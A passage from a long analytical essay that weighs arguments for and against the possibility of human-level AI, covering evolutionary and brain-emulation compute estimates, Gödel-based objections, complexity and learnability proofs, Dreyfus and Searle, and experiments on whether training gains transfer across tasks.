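The formula limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each one was. A single step with odds of one in 10^1000 would fit the record. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that intelligence is probably very rare. If it typically evolved quickly, we would expect to find ourselves on a much younger planet, and a typical time close to the lifetime of the Sun would be a coincidence.

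Which step was hard matters a great deal for AI. If evolution needed luck to produce life or complex cells, engineers can ignore that, because computers don't need cells. If it needed luck to produce neurons or brains, that would be a more serious problem. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary record rules out many, but not all, of the ways intelligence could have been extremely hard to evolve.

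### Computing power

Even if evolution needed no special luck, repeating it might take too much computing. Shulman and Bostrom assume that animals had about 10^25 neurons between them at any time, over a billion years. To simulate all of this in one year, a computer would need between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, depending on how much detail each neuron requires. (Their own inputs seem to give about 10^34 for the lower figure, which makes the task harder still.)

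Estimates of the computing power needed to run one human brain also vary, because nobody knows how much biological detail matters. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a range of 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second from a 2008 study. The 2026 memo gives 1.4 × 10^19 for a moderately detailed model.

Developers seldom publish the computation behind their largest models, but the hardware allows a rough estimate for 2026. Bengio and colleagues describe training that lasts weeks or months on up to hundreds of thousands of chips. At full speed, 300,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would perform 2.6 × 10^27 operations in 100 days. Real runs fall well short of full speed, so 10^27 is a reasonable round figure, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The table compares this figure with the totals for a brain over twenty years and for a rerun of evolution.

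| Task | Total operations |
|---|---|
| Twenty years of one brain, lowest estimate | 6 × 10^23 |
| Large training run, 2026 | About 10^27 |
| Twenty years of one brain, moderately detailed model | 9 × 10^27 |
| Twenty years of one brain, highest estimate | 6 × 10^38 |
| Rerunning evolution, as published | 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 |

Training runs may therefore already use more computation than a person's brain does while growing up, or they may use many orders of magnitude less. They fall short of the lowest estimate for evolution by a factor of about 300 billion. Engineers could need less computation than evolution did, because evolution was not directed at intelligence and much of it went into things like immune systems. Shulman and Bostrom say this might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. With a reduction of 25, today's computers would be more than sufficient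 even for the highest estimate, but with 5 they would fall far short of the lowest.

Hardware is less of an obstacle to emulation, at least for the middle estimate. The memo calculates that one emulation at normal speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips (introduced in 2022), with memory as the tightest constraint. It uses a forecast that the world would have the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, enough for about 2,000 emulations if those chips did nothing else.

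But a machine with enough computing power still needs the right program. The worm is the clearest example. A single modern graphics chip can easily run a model of its 300 neurons, yet nobody has emulated the worm, because researchers don't know enough about what those neurons do.

Artificial evolution would search for the program instead, but it needs a test to select candidates, and it produces whatever does well on that test. Shulman and Bostrom suggest saving computation by selecting for abstract reasoning in a simplified world, without the fast reflexes and excellent eyesight that animals need. This seems a sensible way to make a good reasoner, but it could produce a partial AI that reasons brilliantly and fails at simple visual tasks, such as counting coffee mugs.

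### Which claims the arguments support

The evolutionary and emulation arguments both strongly support the claim that human-level machines are possible. Observer selection does not weaken this support, because an event that happened is possible even if its odds were one in 10^1000. It also does not affect the emulation argument, because people who copy a brain don't have to repeat the luck that produced it. Partly for this reason, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role in 2012.

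The emulation argument also gives the continuation claim some support, and better support than rising test scores do. It specifies what has to progress (scanning, recording and the modelling of neurons) and explains why the steps would add up to a whole human mind, because there is a finite object to copy. Its weak point is the inference from structure to function. The continuation claim will become much more credible if researchers can make that inference for a fly and then a mouse, and less credible if they still can't make it for a worm after another few decades of trying.

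Neither argument supports a date more precise than Chalmers's "within centuries". They also don't support the method claim, because they don't show that more training would bring a language model to human level.

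## Is there a limit that no technical progress could pass?

The human brain is probably nowhere near the limits that physics sets on computing, so those limits don't show that human-level machines are impossible. Several philosophers and scientists nevertheless claim to have found a limit at or below human level. Some argue that a machine could not behave as people do, while others accept that it could but deny that it would have a mind.

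### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving further statements from them, exact enough for a machine to check every step. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent formal system strong enough for simple arithmetic leaves some truths of arithmetic unproved. For any such system F, he showed how to construct a sentence G(F) that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". If F proved G(F), it could also prove that G(F) is provable, which contradicts G(F). So if F is consistent, it cannot prove G(F), and G(F) is therefore true. It follows that a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

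Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, turned the theorem into an argument against mechanical minds:

1. A machine that works by definite rules corresponds to a formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, it cannot produce its own Gödel sentence as a truth.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
4. Therefore no machine can do everything that a mind can do.

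Engineers could add the missing sentence to the machine's axioms, but that would make a different machine with a different Gödel sentence. A rule that kept adding Gödel sentences for ever would not help either, because the enlarged system would still have one.

Lucas thinks people will be able to build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mental behaviour, but not a single machine that simulates all of it. He compares this to the fact that every number has a larger one, but no number is larger than all the others. If he is right, total AI over the whole cognitive range is impossible, but only because of one rather obscure ability. A machine could still match the typical adult, who has never heard of a Gödel sentence.

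The weak point is the third step. Chalmers (1995) explains in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that Gödel's reasoning shows only that G(F) is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that conditional statement too. To assert G(F) outright, a person must also know that F is consistent. If F is the system behind that person's own reasoning, it might be as complicated as the brain, and there is no reason to think that anyone could tell whether F is consistent by inspecting it.

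The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* describes Paul Benacerraf's related objection, made in 1967, that people might not understand their own system well enough even to write down its Gödel sentence. In that case, either no formal system captures human arithmetic, or one does and people cannot comprehend it. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help. They might help write the sentence, but someone would still need to know that the system was consistent.

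Lucas thinks people can reasonably assert their own consistency. They do contradict themselves, but they treat contradictions as mistakes and try to remove them, whereas an inconsistent formal system can prove anything. He adds that we must assume we are consistent to think at all. But even if we need that assumption, it could still be false. Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, which seemed natural until it turned out to contain a contradiction.

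C. H. Whiteley pointed out in 1962 that people have similar blind spots. One example is the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so it is true if he is consistent. Everyone else can assert it without contradiction, but this hardly shows that they have a kind of mind that Lucas lacked.

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and developed a stronger version in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In the stronger version, a mathematician supposes that F captures all the methods of proof open to them. Since they trust those methods, they conclude that F is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. Adding the statement "I am F", which is true by supposition, gives a larger system, F′, that is also sound. They conclude that G(F′) is true. F′ cannot prove this, yet they have worked it out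 from the assumptions that F′ contains, so they cannot be F. Chalmers took this version more seriously because it doesn't require anyone to inspect F and find it consistent.

He thinks the trouble comes from the mathematician's certainty of being sound. Anyone who believes a sentence that amounts to "I do not believe this sentence" is wrong. A reasoner who is certain of never being wrong will therefore conclude that they do not believe it. That makes the sentence true, so they believe it and are wrong. The contradiction arises whether or not the reasoner is a machine, so it is no reason to think that people aren't machines.

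Penrose (1996) replied by restricting the argument to statements that a particular computation never halts. "I do not believe this sentence" is not such a statement, so a reasoner can trust their own judgments about halting without creating the paradox. This seems to answer the objection as Chalmers stated it. But Penrose also says the "I" in his argument is an idealised mathematician. Real mathematicians sometimes accept faulty proofs, and a machine doesn't have to be more reliable than they are to match them.

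Even a sound version of the argument would not refute the possibility claim. Penrose (1990) thinks that the laws of physics allow processes that no computer can properly simulate, probably in an area that physics doesn't yet understand. Chalmers replies that a machine could use such a process too, since it need not be a classical computer. Lucas also allows that a sufficiently complex construction might answer its Gödel question correctly. He would then say that its builders had created a mind and that it was no longer a machine, so the disagreement is partly about words. A sound version of the argument would, however, rule out the method claim, because language models run on ordinary computers.

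### Systems that mathematics cannot model

Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. Jobst Landgrebe founded an AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher. They are materialists, so they don't appeal to anything nonphysical in the mind. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
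2. People cannot obtain a mathematical model that captures the whole behaviour of such a system.
3. Computers can only run mathematical models.
4. Therefore no computer can have human intelligence.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) rests the second step of its argument mainly on a property called non-ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. The paper's example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble in which a coin toss multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6. Averaged over all players, the money grows by 5 per cent a round. But a win and a loss together multiply a player's money by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5 per cent a round. If everyone starts with £100, the expected average after 100 rounds is about £13,000, because a few players win enormous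 amounts, while the typical player has about 50 pence.

Machine learning usually assumes that later cases will come from the same distribution as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith say that human life never meets this condition, because it is non-ergodic and keeps producing new situations. A system that does well in training may therefore still fail afterwards.

Their own example shows a gap in this reasoning. The gamble is non-ergodic, yet two multipliers and a coin describe it completely, and a program could learn them by watching enough rounds. They admit that real complex systems are not so simple, but then non-ergodicity can't be the whole obstacle. They also need to show that human behaviour has too few regularities for any model to exploit. The lack of a guarantee also doesn't mean that a machine will fail, since people often cope with new situations without one.

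Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that a machine can match human performance without copying the brain. He thinks that AI may use any procedure whose outputs fall within the range of human performance. Landgrebe and Smith demand that self-driving cars have the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides, which human drivers don't have.

Engineers also build things to work in conditions that they can't predict. Landgrebe and Smith treat turbulence as one of the simplest complex systems, but one already too complex to model mathematically. Yet airliners fly through turbulent air every day, because they only have to withstand the turbulence and correct their course.

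Landgrebe and Smith accept that people can model parts of a complex system, and that language models capture most of syntax, but they deny that any model could produce the behaviour of the whole, so they are not merely demanding perfection. They add that to simulate a brain from its basic physics, someone would have to specify the state of about 10^26 particles. This is a serious problem for that kind of emulation, but much less of one for training, which needs no model of the brain beforehand. The trained network could also be called an inadequate model, but people would have to test it to find out what it can do.

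Landgrebe and Smith also say that an exact simulation of one brain would not predict an open environment. That is true, but the original brain doesn't predict it either. The simulation would cope as well as the person whose brain it copies, and it doesn't need to do more than that to match them.

Rapaport's other main objection is that they have not proved an impossibility. "Nobody knows how to model complex systems" is a much weaker claim than "nobody could ever know how". They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, but well-established physical laws rule out perpetual motion, and they have no comparable law against AGI. They argue that the necessary advance would have to exceed the invention of calculus, and that Feynman and Heisenberg thought it impossible, which is a reason to expect difficulty but not a proof. If their argument were sound, it would rule out total AI over cognitive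 tasks, bodily tasks and paid work, since all of these require dealing with new situations.

### Is human-like behaviour too hard to learn?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that thinking of human cognition as computation can be useful, but they object to the idea that developers could create human cognition by training machines on data. They claim to prove that this is intractable, meaning the time required grows so quickly with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could finish.

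Their theorem concerns an engineer who can sample pairs, each consisting of a situation and what a person did in it. From these, the engineer must find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, that behaves appropriately slightly more often than chance. If s is a situation, B_s is the set of appropriate behaviours and B is the set of all possible behaviours, the requirement is

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε

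For example, if 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are appropriate, a random choice succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and the program must beat that by a margin of ε. The margin can shrink as the problem gets larger, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of the problem's size. The engineer's method may also fail most of the time, as long as its chance of success stays above a similar limit. These requirements are far weaker than those of total AI.

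The proof shows that anyone who could do this could also solve a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives samples, each pairing a string of bits with a one-bit answer, and must decide whether some short, efficient program predicts the answer perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. To find out which, the solver could run the engineer's learning method on the samples and check whether the resulting program beats chance. But Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, so a fast solution would also give fast solutions to a huge class of problems for which most computer scientists believe none exist.

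Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, accepts that learning is intractable if the samples can come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. But human behaviour is one particular, highly structured distribution. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess. The impossibility proof shows that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. Similarly, people can solve the Sudokus in newspapers even though solving Sudokus of arbitrary size is NP-hard.

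Guerzhoy also points out that the same proof would apply to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, if the labels replaced human behaviour. Yet in 2012 researchers trained a network to classify these photographs well. The proof would even imply that learning to separate dark images from bright ones is intractable.

The proof covers only distributions that a computer can sample efficiently, and Van Rooij has suggested that this restriction matters. Guerzhoy answers that it still admits a lot of behaviour that nobody has shown people can produce, such as the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that a learner can find no usable pattern. Arguing that people can carry out any procedure, including that one, might not repair the proof, because people have limited working memory and would need pen and paper. If the training data included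 their written steps, learning might become much easier.

Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch language and literature site, reports the theorem with the condition "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Developers make such assumptions all the time, because every learning system is better suited to some patterns than to others. The networks that first succeeded on ImageNet, for example, had an architecture well suited to images. Nobody has proved whether a suitable architecture exists for the whole of human behaviour, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have settled the matter. Repairing the proof would require a mathematical description of human behaviour.

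If the situation is the text so far and the behaviour is the next word a person wrote, language models predict behaviour far better than chance. One success cannot refute a theorem about how difficulty grows, but it makes it harder to believe that human behaviour is hopelessly hard to learn. Even a repaired theorem would apply only to learning from examples, not to brain emulation, so it would count only against the method claim.

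### Skill, bodies and situations

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised programs that stored knowledge as explicit facts and rules. He thought skilled people mostly don't follow rules. An experienced driver responds to the whole situation, and knows what matters in it from years of living in a body, with needs and purposes. Writing this skill down would require rules about ice, ambulances and balls rolling into the road, and then more rules about when each one applies. If Dreyfus was right, a machine without a body could not be total even over cognitive tasks, because everyday judgment also depends on what people learn by living in one.

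Neural networks avoid the problem of writing rules. As Chalmers notes, Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be a mechanical system that doesn't work by manipulating symbols, and engineers can build such systems. Dreyfus later argued that a network could generalise as people do only if it had something like a human body and human needs. Language models have learned a good deal of common sense from text written by people with bodies, which suggests that he overstated this. Their mistakes about positions and directions in *Humanity's First Exam* fit his view better, though poor training on images could also explain them.

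In any case, the argument does not apply to a robot that learns by acting in the world. Landgrebe and Smith think that robots cannot acquire practical intelligence either, because it works below the level of consciousness and nobody could ever supply the training data. But a robot can produce some of its own data, for example by trying to pick up cups and recording which ones it drops.

### The Chinese room

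In his best-known argument, published in 1980, John Searle claims that running a program is not enough for understanding. He imagines a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person looks up the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and passes out other characters. The rulebook is so good that the answers look like a native speaker's, yet the person doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle reasons that a computer running the same program would have nothing that the person lacks, so it wouldn't understand Chinese either.

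The usual reply is that the person is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside the person, who still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that the memorised program might produce a second mind that the person is unaware of. It is hard to know how much weight to give intuitions here, because a program that could hold such a conversation might take a person millions of years to run by hand, which is very different from looking up characters in a book.

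Searle accepted that machines can think, and Rapaport quotes his remark that our bodies and brains are themselves machines. But he claimed that to think, a machine needs the brain's causal powers as well as the right program. Chalmers disagrees. He holds that a system that duplicated both our behaviour and our internal computational structure would share the important inner features of a mind. This would include a faithful brain emulation, but not necessarily a language model, which could produce similar answers with a very different structure.

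The table separates what each argument implies about behaviour from what it implies about inner life.

| Argument | Could a program behave as people do? | Would it have an inner life? |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas | Not in every respect | No, since only a conscious being can fully reflect on itself |
| Penrose | No, because some human thinking is not computable | No, because consciousness needs special physics |
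| Landgrebe and Smith | No | No, because nobody can model the mind |
| van Rooij and colleagues | Not by learning from examples | The theorem doesn't cover this |
| Dreyfus | Not by rules alone, and probably not without a body | Not his main question |
| Searle | Yes, for the sake of argument | Not merely by running the program |

Searle's argument counts against total AI only with respect to inner features, because the person in the room answers every question as well as a native speaker.

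### What machines have done since

Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and two years later a program called Mac Hack beat him. He protested that he had only been describing the programs of the time. His more important claim, that explicit rules would not produce common sense, has held up well, since the systems that now show the most common sense learned it from examples.

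In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Landgrebe and Smith argued that AGI is impossible because nobody can model human dialogue mathematically, and so no program can emulate it. In passages of their later book that Rapaport quotes, they say that one could not even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. They predict that inadequate models will fail to understand puns and will answer urgent cries for help with routine questions. Language models now explain puns and hold long conversations on almost any subject, though they still make odd mistakes. Either a trained network is the kind of mathematical model they thought impossible, or a machine can handle most human dialogue without such a model.

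Their 2026 paper predicts that constantly renewed tests will show that machines can't cope with sequences of words absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is already false, because almost any paragraph someone types is a new sequence, and machines cope with those. A fairer reading is that machines will fail in unfamiliar kinds of situation. The Navier–Stokes proof and GPT-6 Astra's results in the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3 count against this, though neither shows that a machine can handle every new situation.

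Landgrebe and Smith make a stronger case when they criticise benchmarks. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, after finding that several companies' models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. But OpenAI had also audited 138 problems that a strong model had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Some of the tests rejected correct solutions, which made the model look worse than it was. Landgrebe and Smith agree that faulty benchmarks don't prove their thesis.

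The arguments from Gödel are harder to test. In 1986 the computer scientist Natarajan Shankar used a theorem-proving program to check a proof of Gödel's theorem, so a machine can at least verify the reasoning that Lucas relied on. Lucas also expected an inconsistent machine to affirm every statement. Language models contradict themselves, sometimes within a single conversation, but they are still fairly selective about what they affirm because they don't derive each statement from earlier ones by strict logic. People may also be consistent only in this loose sense.

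## Does success at some tasks bring success at all tasks nearer?

Nobody has established a limit that rules out human-level machines, but that doesn't mean each new success brings them nearer. A success does so if engineers can reuse its method on the next task, which shortens the remaining work, or if it is evidence that the remaining work is possible. Anyone who infers total AI from partial AI needs at least one of these conditions to hold, and critics of the inference say people usually assume this without argument.

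### The first-step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel coined the term "first-step fallacy", and Hubert Dreyfus later adopted it. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes Dreyfus's 2012 definition. The fallacy is to claim that researchers have been inching along a continuum towards AI ever since their first programs, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, said this was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

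A monkey at the top of a tree is closer to the moon, but no tree reaches that far, and climbing doesn't teach anyone how to build a rocket. The inference from partial to total success is mistaken, but its conclusion may still be true, since people did eventually land on the moon. Dreyfus thought that common sense had always been the unexpected obstacle on the supposed continuum from partial to total artificial intelligence.

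Mitchell, a computer scientist, lists four fallacies, the first of which is that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum. People hailed the chess computer Deep Blue and IBM's question-answering system Watson as "first steps", and the language model GPT-3 as a step towards general intelligence. Her historical evidence consists largely of failed forecasts. In 1960 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the 1980s companies put their hopes in expert systems, which applied rules supplied by human specialists. These programs often failed in new situations because the specialists relied on common sense that nobody had written into the rules.

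Mitchell adds that people misjudge how much work is left because they judge a task's difficulty by how hard they find it. Researchers at DeepMind called Go one of the most challenging domains, but Mitchell thought the party game charades was far beyond any machine. If machines tend to first master the tasks that people find hard, they may succeed at many impressive tasks while most of the work remains to be done.

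She expected the field's cycle of enthusiasm and disappointment to continue, and wrote that nobody yet knew how to give machines common sense or the ability to make analogies. Five years later there has been no new slump, and language models have gained much common sense. GPT-3 was also a real step, since developers made its much broader successors by extending the same method. Her point about easy and hard tasks has held up better. The best models can prove new theorems, but most of their mistakes on *Humanity's First Exam* came from misreading pictures that any sighted adult can read.

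Erik Larson, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, makes a stronger claim in his book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The website Conversational Leadership quotes him as saying that narrow successes get us "not one step closer to general intelligence". According to The Wire Science's *In Erik Larson’s New Book, a Cogent Case Against the Inevitability*, his argument depends on a distinction between three kinds of inference. Deduction works out what must be true if the premises are. Induction generalises from past cases. Abduction guesses at a plausible explanation, as when someone sees a wet street on a dry morning and concludes that a cleaning lorry has been past. Larson says that early AI relied on deduction, that deep learning relies on induction, and that abduction can't be reduced to either.

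He disputes that human-level AI is inevitable, but not that it is possible. According to Mind Matters (2021), he told an audience that the AI of the time was inadequate for general intelligence and that people would have to invent something new. FARSIGHT's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Myth?* reports his forecast that the field's current path will not lead to human-level machines any time soon.

Larson may be right that abduction is a separate kind of inference, but his conclusion doesn't follow. A system may reason differently from how it was trained. Evolution selected only for reproduction, yet it produced people who can reason by abduction. Language models learn by induction from text, but they can suggest several reasons why a street might be wet. People have to test whether the models do this well enough in unfamiliar cases, because classifying inferences can't settle that question.

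### Why a success does not reveal its method

Roitblat (2025) argues in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* that passing a test does not show that a system has general intelligence. A system with general intelligence would pass, but so might one using a method that works only for that test. Inferring general intelligence from the pass affirms the consequent, like inferring rain from a wet street when a lorry may have sprayed it.

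One of his examples is a puzzle about a chequerboard with 32 black and 32 red squares. If two red squares at opposite corners are cut off, can 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, cover the remaining 62? Suppose two programs correctly answer no. One tried arrangement after arrangement. The other used the fact that every domino covers one black and one red square, while the damaged board has 32 black squares and only 30 red ones. Both programs get full marks on this puzzle, but on a much larger board the first might never finish, while the second would answer at once.

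So the same score can be a dead end or a real advance, depending on what produced it. Roitblat went further and predicted that current models could only repeat insights that people had already published. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is strong evidence against that prediction, but the significance of a score still depends on the method behind it. This is a reason to look at what happened to the method after each famous success.

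### Deep Blue, AlphaZero and language models

In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, argued that winning at chess would require general intelligence. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching a tree of possible moves and replies. Its chess-specific machinery was no use for translating a letter or recognising a face. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes narrow AI systems as ones that people usually have to reprogram or reconfigure when the task changes even a little, and Deep Blue fits that description.

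DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, given only the rules. The same learning method worked for all three games, so success at the first shortened the work on the others. But engineers trained a separate network for each game, and the network that played chess could not play Go. The method also needed exact rules, a clear winner and millions of practice games, which is why it did not carry over directly to tasks such as running a school.

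Language models are different because a single network acquires many abilities at once. Predicting the next word well requires more than grammar. To continue "The train left at 9.40 and took 35 minutes, so it arrived at", a model has to add, and to continue a French translation of an English sentence, it has to translate. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig point out in their 2023 essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that large models can translate between pairs of languages that have no example translations in the training data.

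Users can also set tasks that no developer had in mind. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig coined the word "equiantonyms" for opposites with the same number of letters, such as "give" and "take", and a model can look for examples as soon as it reads the definition. They call this in-context learning, because the model picks up the task from the prompt. They consider earlier systems that handled several tasks narrow, since engineers had chosen all the tasks beforehand. Willison (2026) quotes the writer Robin Sloan making a similar contrast with landmark systems from the Perceptron to AlphaFold, each trained for one purpose.

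| System | Could engineers reuse the method? | Did one trained system have the other abilities? | Who could set a new task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Hardly, outside similar games | No | Engineers, by rebuilding it |
| AlphaZero | Yes, for games with exact rules | No, one network per game | Engineers, by supplying rules and retraining |
| Language models | Yes, for very many tasks | Yes, to varying degrees | Users, in ordinary words |

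Larson's "not one step closer" is a fair description of Deep Blue. It is too harsh a judgment of AlphaZero, and it is wrong about language models, at least for tasks that people can describe in words.

### Is language the task that opens the rest?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, has a bolder explanation of the third case. He told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. In *What is Intelligence?* (2025), he goes further and argues that prediction and intelligence are equivalent. He also says that nobody expected a very good next-word predictor to become "a real AI".

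People write about nearly everything they do, so a perfect predictor of human writing would need a great deal of human knowledge and reasoning. This is a good argument about a perfect predictor, but actual models are imperfect, and training rewards them for being right on average. If one word in 100,000 depended on some ability, a model without that ability would score almost as well on average, so training would put little pressure on it to acquire the ability. So predicting language perfectly could be AGI-complete in theory even if every real language model lacked some human abilities.

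Some knowledge is also never written down. A cyclist can write at length about balance without teaching anyone how to stay upright. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig set limits of this kind. They say that models can perform competently at almost any information task that people can do, that can be posed and answered in words, and on which performance can be measured. This describes a very broad partial AI, but it leaves out making a bed and perhaps comforting a friend.

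In people, other mental abilities don't depend on language. Musser notes that some people who lose the ability to speak or understand words after brain damage can still play chess, do mathematics and compose music. Agüera y Arcas says that language models, unlike people, have no clean separation between language and reasoning. The human case doesn't support his claim, but it doesn't refute it either. Joscha Bach, another AGI researcher, objected that a truly intelligent system wouldn't have to read the whole internet. His objection is serious by Chollet's measure, which rewards efficient learning, but it has little bearing on how many abilities a model ends up with.

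### Tools and training worlds

A model can also gain abilities it hasn't learned by passing work to other programs, and Agüera y Arcas considers language a gateway for this reason. Tool use lets earlier narrow successes, such as the chess programs that followed Deep Blue, become parts of a broader system. But someone must first build the tool, and the model must detect when a task requires it.

Developers train models to act, and not only talk, by letting them practise in environments such as simulated offices, databases and shops. *Agent-World* (2026) trained models with 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978 environments and tested them on four kinds of task that involve using software tools. The average score rose from 18.4 to 38.5 per cent as the number of environments increased. Most of the improvement came between 10 and 500 environments, after which each addition helped less. *EnvFactory*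 (2026) found a similar pattern with only 50, 75 and 85 environments, though its evidence for diminishing returns is weak because the last step added just ten.

Models can supply some of the practice themselves. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), one language model simulated environments in which another learned to act. Agents that practised in entirely fictional worlds got better at real search tasks, and some simulated training worked better than training with a live search engine. The benefits shrank when the simulations started from descriptions that weren't detailed enough.

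These results count in favour of the inference from partial to total artificial intelligence, since practice on some tasks improved performance on others. But the agents were tested on software tasks much like those they were trained on. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) warns that agents trained in a few fixed environments often fail when the rules change. Training on two thousand kinds of software may teach an agent a lot about using another kind but nothing about how to calm an angry customer.

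### Does training on mathematics improve anything else?

Automatic checks give models almost unlimited practice in mathematics. If that practice made them better at everything, the lack of such checks elsewhere would hardly matter. Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested how far gains in mathematics spread to other tasks.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first examined more than 20 publicly available reasoning models from other developers. In most of those that did well at mathematics, the gains had not carried over to other domains. The models differed in many ways, so the researchers then trained copies of one model, with 14 billion adjustable connections, on mathematics alone. Some copies imitated worked solutions from a larger model. Another was trained by reinforcement learning, in which it wrote its own solutions and got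 a reward when the final answer was right.

Reinforcement learning and imitation of step-by-step reasoning both greatly improved the model's mathematics. On four tests that need little reasoning, such as answering questions in a conversation and following instructions, the model's average score rose from 45.7 to 53.2 with reinforcement learning but fell to 21.1 with imitation. Reinforcement learning changed the model's internal workings and choice of words much less, which may be why it did less damage. Training on the same problems can therefore improve or worsen a model's other abilities, depending on the method.

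The gain from reinforcement learning is less general than the average implies. Huan and colleagues measure transfer with an index:

transfer = 100 × (average relative gain on the other tests) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

For the four non-reasoning tests the index was 29.3, a little under a third of the relative gain in mathematics. Most of this comes from the conversation test, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2, a relative gain of 182 per cent. The other three scores rose by between 1 and 14 per cent, and without the conversation test the index would be about 5. The model was already fluent, so its low starting score in conversation may also be partly due to not answering in the expected form.

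Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, ran a better controlled comparison. They trained a smaller model with reinforcement learning on 5,000 prompts at a time, and varied only the kind of prompt and the source of the reward. For mathematics, a program could check the final answer. For open-ended chat, a reward model trained on human preferences scored the whole response. The table compares two of the trained models with the original.

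| Test | Before training | After mathematics with an automatic check | After chat with a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Harder competition mathematics (AIME) | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA) | 43.4 | 43.4 | 49.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| Open-ended conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

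Mathematics training improved programming by 24 points, although the prompts contained almost no programming. It also improved conversation, but less than half as much as chat training did, and it did not improve answers to the science questions. Another model, trained on 46 times as many questions with checkable answers from many subjects, scored 30.3 on the same conversation test, still below the model trained on chat.

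Chat training, however, improved mathematics and programming almost as much as mathematics training did. Yin and colleagues also found that 1,000 prompts were enough to produce most of the gains on checkable tasks. A thousand chat prompts could not teach a model to program, so the training probably brought out abilities that the model already had from pre-training. If so, these experiments show how easily developers can improve the use of existing abilities, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the benefits of training can spread to an ability that pre-training never supplied.

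The conversation scores also call for caution because a language model judged the conversations. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) asked seven students of English and psychology to compare 60 pairs of short stories. In each pair, one story came from a model trained to reason and the other from a model without that training, and the students didn't know which was which. An automatic judge built from language models preferred the reasoning model's story in 98.3 per cent of pairs, while the students gave the reasoning model's stories 55.2 per cent of their votes.

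They chose GPT-5 over the older GPT-4o about 60 to 63 per cent of the time, but chose DeepSeek-R1 over DeepSeek-V3, its closest counterpart without reasoning training, only 42.9 per cent of the time. All these results are compatible with no real preference, and the models in each pair differed in more than their reasoning training. The study therefore can't rule out a modest benefit, but it is evidence against the idea that better mathematics brings an obvious improvement in fiction. *R2-Write* (2026) also found that deep reasoning helps creative writing much less than it helps mathematics.

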